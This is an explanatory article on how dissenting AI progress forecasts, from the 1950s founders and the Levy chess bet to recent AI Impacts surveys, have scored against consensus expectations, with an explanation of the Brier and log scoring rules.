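# How contrarian AI forecasts have scored against mainstream expectations

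## What makes a forecast contrarian, and how to score one

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect work and the economy. People have published such forecasts for about seventy years and have rarely agreed. Some expected machines to match people much sooner than their contemporaries did, and others expected progress to slow or stop. Governments, companies and researchers now plan around such forecasts, so it matters whether the minorities have predicted better than the majority. Judging this requires deciding who counts as a minority and what counts as a good prediction, neither of which is obvious.

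A *consensus forecast* is the central expectation of a stated group at a stated date, such as the median answer in a survey or the price in a prediction market. A *contrarian* or *dissenting* forecast differs greatly from a named group's consensus when it is made, whether or not it turns out to be right. *Bullish dissent* is a forecast that AI will progress or spread faster than the consensus forecast, and *sceptical dissent* is a forecast that it will do so more slowly.

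### The group, the date and the distance

A forecast is contrarian only relative to a particular group's expectations. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", roughly AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave this about a 6% chance. Greenblatt was sceptical compared with Anthropic, but also thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

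Greenblatt expects faster AI progress than the general public does. In spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put his median date for "AI R&D parity" at early 2031, meaning he gave it a 50% chance of happening by then. Parity is the point where a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who works on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public gave a median of 2037 for a much easier milestone, AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Experts said 2030, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2028.

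Even those experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than Greenblatt does. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Greenblatt's median is around 2034 for AI that beats the top human experts at remote work, which is if anything a harder test.

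None of this stands out among AI safety researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, had a median of early 2030 for parity in AI research, about a year before Greenblatt's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was more bullish. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had just moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a broader comparison, covering 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and Epoch AI describes their outlook as fairly common within the AI safety community.

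Whether a forecast is contrarian depends as much on its date as on the group it is compared with. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, even after moving two years later over the previous year. A forecast of 2033 was therefore decades earlier than the median in 2020 but matched it in early 2026. Individual forecasts also change quickly. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, Greenblatt's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 roughly doubled, from 15% to a little under 30%.

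Distance is the vaguest of the three ingredients because there is no agreed cut-off. A group's reported uncertainty gives a rough scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 (again assuming that it comes before 2100), so a median of 2034 falls outside that range, while a median of 2045 is hardly contrarian. For small probabilities, the gap in percentage points is misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. The gap is only about six points, but the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

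### Four kinds of claim

A *probability with a deadline* is the easiest claim to score. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by 31 December 2026. By that date it will either have happened or not, and a formula can turn the 10% and the outcome into a score.

A *date*, such as "AGI in 2050", reveals only one of the forecaster's probabilities that the event will happen by various deadlines. Once the event has happened, the error in years is a usable score. Until then, one can score only the deadlines that have passed, so a forecaster who has given only the date 2050 can't be scored in 2026.

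A *level* is a quantity on a given day, such as a sum of money or an AI system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). In Epoch AI's analysis, respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. A ratio describes a miss better than a difference does when the quantity multiplies from year to year, as revenue does here. A range is more informative than a single figure. For the same three companies in December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion.

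The last kind is a claim that something is *impossible*. "AI will never do this" has no deadline, so a single counterexample refutes it, but no amount of waiting confirms it. Taken literally, it means a probability of 0%, though many people who say "never" presumably mean something weaker, such as "very unlikely in the next twenty years". One could score that weaker claim if they had made it, but choosing a number for them afterwards is guesswork.

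Some claims in the first three forms are nearly as hard to score because they lack a probability. Anthropic wrote in one place that it expected powerful AI by early 2027 and in another only that it could emerge that soon, so Greenblatt had to assume that the company meant a probability of about 50%. Yes-or-no predictions have a related weakness. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if partial hits don't count. That rate would be very good if the forecasts were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties, and without probabilities readers can't tell which they were.

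### The Brier score and the log score

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* when nobody can raise their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. The obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone rolling a fair die who believes the chance of a six is about 17% but would get a better average score under this rule by declaring 5%.

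Weather forecasters met the problem early. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that they could end up playing the scoring system instead of analysing the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a squared error, which in its usual modern form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. One averages it over many questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is a confident error, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.)

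The main alternative is older in spirit than it looks. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to work by Good in 1952:

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A higher log score is better, and 0 is perfect. The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they treat extreme forecasts differently. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, the log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not.

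Now suppose that the consensus gives an event 10% and a dissenter gives it 40%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, consensus (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, dissenter (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Log score, consensus (10%) | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Log score, dissenter (40%) | −0.92 | −0.51 |

If the event happens, the dissenter is ahead by 0.45 on the Brier score. If it does not, the consensus is ahead by 0.15. The dissenter gains three times as much from a win as the consensus does, so the two break even when such events happen one time in four. That 25% is the midpoint between 10% and 40%, and not by accident. If events of some type really happen with frequency q, the expected Brier score of a person who always says p is

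q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, q. The forecaster closer to q therefore scores better on average. The log score measures distance differently, and its break-even point is slightly lower, at about 23%.

A dissenter can therefore score worse than the consensus on most questions and still be the better forecaster. If the event happens in six of twenty such questions, the consensus scores better on the other fourteen, but the dissenter has the better average Brier score, 0.22 against 0.25.

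Short records prove little, even when they include the forecasts people have forgotten. If a dissenter gives 40% on each of ten independent questions, the consensus gives 10%, and 40% is exactly right, the dissenter will still score worse than the consensus about one time in six. Questions about AI are also rarely independent, because a single strong model can settle several of them in the same week.

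The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to forecasts of dates and levels. It adds up the Brier scores for the forecaster's whole distribution at every possible threshold ("by 2030", "by 2031" and so on). Gneiting and Raftery show that if someone names one year with complete certainty, the score is simply the number of years the forecast was off by. Unlike the log score, it gives credit for a near miss, which is useful when forecasters were right about what would happen but wrong about the year.

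### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Experts often fall short of this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting predictions from political experts, said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events the experts were 90% confident about happened more like 70% of the time. Brier's weather forecasters did worse with high probabilities. When they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

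Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one bold forecast cannot demonstrate it. Greenblatt makes this point in Anthropic's favour. If the company meant that its prediction had a 50% chance of coming true, a failure in 2027 would be as likely as a success, and on its own it should not change anyone's mind very much.

Calibration is not enough either. Brier gives an example of ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts separated the wet occasions from the dry ones and scored better, at about 0.10. A dissenter likewise has to say something informative about particular events, not just be generally optimistic or gloomy.

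### Resolution and bad timing

*Resolution* means deciding how a question came out, using criteria fixed in advance. If a forecast is vague, someone has to write those criteria first. Greenblatt proposed counting Anthropic's prediction as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot automate AI research, other scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote white-collar jobs. By that standard, the prediction is still open in December 2026.

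Even carefully worded forecasts can be disputed. Cotra gave about a 20% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with formal proof checkers verifying the results. Some people objected that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra called the result ambiguous but felt that AI had beaten the forecast in spirit. A question can also become moot. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then dropped the category.

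Some forecasts get the direction right and the date wrong. *AI 2027* describes very fast progress from 2025 through 2027. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in the first year had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone due in 24 months takes about 37. A deadline question would count that as a miss, although a forecast of no progress would be much further off.

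Forecasters who say they were right but early may be wrong. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* lists "off on timing" among the defences that experts used after failed predictions, along with the close call and bad luck. The claim can be checked by comparing the forecast's error with a rival's. Suppose a dissenter predicts 2030 and the consensus is 2050. If the event happens in 2036, the dissenter missed by 6 years and the consensus by 14, so the claim is reasonable. If it happens in 2043, the consensus was closer.

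A question such as "Will AI do this before 2030?" can resolve yes in any month but can resolve no only at the deadline. A scorecard from December 2026 that includes only settled questions will therefore contain too many yeses and make bullish forecasters look better than they should. Metaculus deals with this by averaging each score over the question's full planned life, counting the time after an early resolution as zero.

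### Against the consensus of the same date

A fair test compares a dissenter's score with the consensus score on the same question at the same date, rather than with a perfect score. Questions differ in difficulty, so Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. The date matters because a median forecast from 2026 draws on six years of evidence that nobody had in 2020. Metaculus makes this comparison with its Peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Subtracting other people's scores gives forecasters no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

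A forecast can miss the outcome badly and still beat the consensus. In December 2024, in the same survey that Epoch AI later analysed, Cotra forecast that the three AI companies' annualised revenue would be about $17 billion at the end of 2025. It was over $30 billion, and Cotra wrote of having "completely bombed" the question. But the survey's median was $16 billion, so Cotra's forecast was slightly more accurate than the consensus. It was also too close to the consensus for the miss to count as evidence against contrarian forecasts.

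## Predictions made before 2012

Hardly anyone recorded the consensus on AI in the field's first two decades. The first survey to ask computer scientists when machines would match human adults dates from 1972. For earlier forecasts, one has to work out who was in the minority from what individual researchers predicted and how their colleagues reacted.

### The founders' deadlines

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, made the best-known early forecasts in a 1957 talk published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints them. The boldest was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that within those ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics accepted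 as having "considerable aesthetic value". In the same period, they predicted, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

The chess forecast is the easiest of these to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so it took forty years instead of ten. The score for the theorem forecast depends on which theorems count as important. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old. That proof fulfils the forecast 59 years after the deadline, though some people would accept an earlier and lesser theorem. The music forecast can hardly be scored. Simon mentioned in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's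 compositions aesthetically interesting, so on a lenient reading the forecast had almost come true when he made it.

Simon also wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. That moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980, and the forecast failed either way. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical settings and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them, so this qualifies the economic forecast more than the technical one.

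The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast of when machine intelligence would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, plus or minus ten years. All of these dates have passed. The 1965 forecast receives only a small penalty under the Brier score because Good expressed little confidence in it.

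Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Because he said "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation has no exact length, but the forecast had failed by 2000 on any ordinary reading.

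It is probably unfair to score Minsky on the most extreme quotation attributed to him. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record of him endorsing that range is from 1981, so his memory is not conclusive either.

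### What their colleagues thought

Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized Simon and Newell's talk, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms. He was criticizing the vocabulary, not the ten-year deadline.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, co-organised the 1956 Dartmouth project that launched the field of AI. Yet in 1963 he thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He also expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. That sceptical forecast, which included a rough date, held up.

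John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical than Shannon. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The 1972 survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early. The 42% who expected a longer wait were right, even if AGI arrived in 2026, as some believe.

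Minsky's generation-long timetable was a minority view by 1972, even among people close to the field. It may have been more popular in 1967, before a run of disappointments. Such optimism was common among the founders: the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to publish one. The founders' failed forecasts were bullish dissent relative to computer scientists in general, but consensus among the handful of people who led the field.

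### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus was a contrarian about AI and a philosopher with no background in computing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he compared AI researchers to alchemists. He argued that early successes in AI projects repeatedly led to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too and that decent chess programs were still far off. He also thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language, because people resolve ambiguity through context and through unconscious processes that nobody knew how to program.

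In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged that Dreyfus was right on most of this, and for the right reasons. They contrasted him with the organisers of the Dartmouth project, who had excellent credentials and a plan carefully broken into parts. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form abstractions. An outsider judging by expertise in 1965 would have wrongly believed them over Dreyfus.

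Dreyfus overreached when he extended his criticism of the methods of the day to computers in general. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that in the long run intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Digital computers have since become world-class at chess, translation and mathematics. Muehlhauser, reading him more charitably, thinks he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time. Even so, his short-term forecast was much better than his long-term one.

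In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, after which the British government stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. That decision amounted to a forecast that the work would not pay off soon, which was correct for human-level AI but too pessimistic for narrower software. By 1986 R1, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules to a single task), was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Britain had restored the funding by then. Lighthill was less of a dissenter than Dreyfus had been, because by the early to mid-1970s, on Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was.

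### David Levy's chess bet

At a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 (then $1,250) against it, and that their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet*. The stakes were even, so McCarthy should have put the chance of a computer win above 50% and Levy should have put it below.

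Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match under tournament conditions within ten years. Two more AI researchers, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, later joined McCarthy's side and more than doubled the stakes, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *David Levy*. For most of the decade Levy saw no point in a formal match because the programs were too weak, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe. Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 3½–1½. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki had still not paid in February 1979.

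Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984, but the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. McCarthy was right that a program would beat Levy, but he lost the bet because his date was eleven years too early.

A smaller wager shows how much such dates depend on whether anyone does the work. In 1974 Levy bet the American programmers of a chess program called Chaos $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play one endgame, rook and pawn against rook, correctly. They never started the work, and paid him. In December 1974 he made the same bet in Moscow with Vladimir Arlazarov, a developer of the Soviet program Kaissa, for twelve bottles of vodka against twelve of Scotch. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh tested Kaissa on 27 December 1975, four days before the deadline, and it passed.

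Levy was clearly a dissenter at a conference of AI researchers, but probably not among chess players. In his own account, he treats McCarthy's remark as obviously absurd, coming from a man he had just beaten.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so anyone who put a date on it stood out. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match his estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, object that this method works only if AI needs no new insights, because nobody can predict when an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, will come.

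Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, also reasoned from exponential trends in computing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes many predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is impressive if the predictions were as specific as the graders thought, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil beat the consensus, because there are no probabilities or rival forecast to compare. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. He did much worse on the predictions for 2019. Slashdot reports that assessors found 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, and that many of the misses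 were about virtual reality.

Ray Kurzweil's main forecast is still open. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a person, and he has a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045.

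In December 2009, Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. His forecast has barely changed since. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he still gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, in an interview that 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarised in Chinese. He also rejected claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived, although those claims, if right, would mean his 2009 forecast was correct.

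Legg's wording has changed a little since 2009, and "minimal AGI" may be an easier target than "human level". But his date was far from the mainstream for most of that time. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was still some 50 years off. Assuming those forecasters meant the same thing by AGI as Legg, his forecast of 2028 will prove closer than theirs if AGI arrives before 2049. Some of his peers now expect AGI about as soon as he does. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects it in two to three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast is later, at 2050.

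### Two studies of old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 published predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Just over a third were 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

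The study's most striking result, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, was a mistake caused by misreading a spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, though their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the original claim.

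Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, futurists in 47%, and other AI researchers in 27%. Legg's forecast was therefore typical of AGI researchers but optimistic by the standards of the wider field.

The study also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had passed looked much like those still open, and took this as a sign that the newer ones shared the same biases. That inference is weak. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast that had come due had failed, and any that would prove right had to be among those still open. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has a similar problem. It lists 23 forecasters who missed, all but one of them too early, but a search for missed deadlines will mostly find optimists.

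Muehlhauser read several histories of AI alongside the original forecasts. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers had exaggerated it, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. He also sorted 65 forecasts by source, from the collection that includes Moravec's. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. More than two thirds of these forecasts come from those three narrow sources, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from them.

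He also asked himself whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits he can't be sure, since he already knew how the next fifty years had gone.

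## Surveys of AI researchers and the spread of opinion inside them

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, runs the longest series of surveys on when researchers expect AI to reach particular milestones. Her project, AI Impacts, got answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again.

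Collections of old predictions cover only people who chose to publish one. Grace's team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views about the future, and asked nearly identical questions in each survey. The answers therefore show the consensus at the time of each survey, how many researchers disagreed with it, and by how much.

### From three answers to a curve

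*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, including four of the 39 tasks. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

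To turn three points into a full forecast, the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This gives a smooth curve that starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control its shape. They then averaged everyone's curves:

group probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t, and so on. If three people give 5%, 20% and 80% for 2040, the group's probability for 2040 is 35%. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

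Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so when one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But the group result barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 2%, but the mean was 12.3% because a bullish minority raised it. For distant dates the opposite happens, as people who expect automation to take centuries pull the mean down. The published consensus for the near future uses the mean, so it already includes some of the dissent, and a bullish forecaster differs less from it than from a typical respondent. Adamczewski used the median instead, but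 had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

### Scoring the milestones

In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys in "Through a Glass Darkly", an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. The article is the source for the 2016 and 2022 medians below and for the years in which AI managed simple code and a school essay. The 2023 entries are upper limits because Grace and colleagues put the 50% date at 2028 or earlier for the last two tasks and within ten years for the others.

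| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Feasible | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | 2021 | 2016: 5 years too late; 2022: 4 years too late |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | 2023 | 2016: none; 2022: 2 years too late |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | 2033 or earlier | No agreed year | Unsettled |
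| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 or earlier | Early 2026 at the latest | At least 2 years too late if the median was 2028 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 or earlier | Early 2026 at the latest | At least 2 years too late if the median was 2028 |

The dates for the last two are cautious. By spring 2026, Greenblatt reported that AI could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to check, and both of these jobs are small by comparison. The song is harder to judge because it only has to be good enough to chart, whether or not it does. If AI can already write such a song, the 2022 median was at least three years too late.

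Alexander judged that the experts in the 2016 survey had got it "just right". He counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six too late. The outcome fell outside their 90% interval only once, when they were too confident that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*. If half a year counts as an error, his table shows eight too early instead of six, but the experts still erred in both directions.

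That verdict no longer holds for the whole list. In 2016 the experts put 28 of the 32 milestones at 2026 or earlier, and some of the rest decades later. They expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems in 2066, forty years later than it did. Their dates were good for many tasks involving language, too early for laundry and some video games, and far too late for mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though he scored different forecasts, covering the previous 18 months.

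The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones by 2023, all earlier than the median date. Three had been reached before the survey, but the experts still put them years in the future. Grace's team had kept them to leave the questions unchanged. The experts didn't expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away.

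The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the experts' bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance, which is better evidence of bias. If the experts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

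Alexander suspects that the 2016 experts were partly lucky. He cites "Platt's law", the observation that people always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Respondents may have been expressing how hard a task sounded, with five or ten years meaning "hard but not impossible". Anyone who always answers like that will be right once, when the technology really is five or ten years off. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical median date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. The experts also predicted the order of tasks poorly. The order they expected in 2022 had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI managed the tasks.

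### Did the early minority do better?

AI Impacts has released the anonymised individual answers, but the medians alone are enough for many of the comparisons. For example, the quarter of respondents who expected a milestone soonest gave dates earlier than the median. If the median was too early or exactly right, their dates were less accurate than the median. If the median was too late, their dates were more accurate, unless they were too early by more than the median was too late.

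In the 2022 survey, the quarter of respondents with the earliest forecasts were more accurate than the median on all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023. AI reached all nine before the survey or within about a year after it, so a forecast could hardly have been too early.

In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was more accurate than the early quarter's on ten of the 16 milestones that could be scored by 2023. The ten included folding laundry, playing *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds*, and providing telephone banking, which even the median respondent had expected too soon, as well as the essay and poker milestones, where the median was exact. The early quarter did better on Python code and on constructing a new view of a scene from a video. It also did better on four others, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, provided that its dates for them were later than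 2018.

Respondents who expected faster progress than most of their peers were therefore less accurate than those peers more often than not in the 2016 survey, but more accurate every time in the 2022 survey. This difference reflects the timing of AI Impacts' surveys more than forecasting skill. The results also can't show whether the same people were right repeatedly, because each respondent gave dates for only a few tasks.

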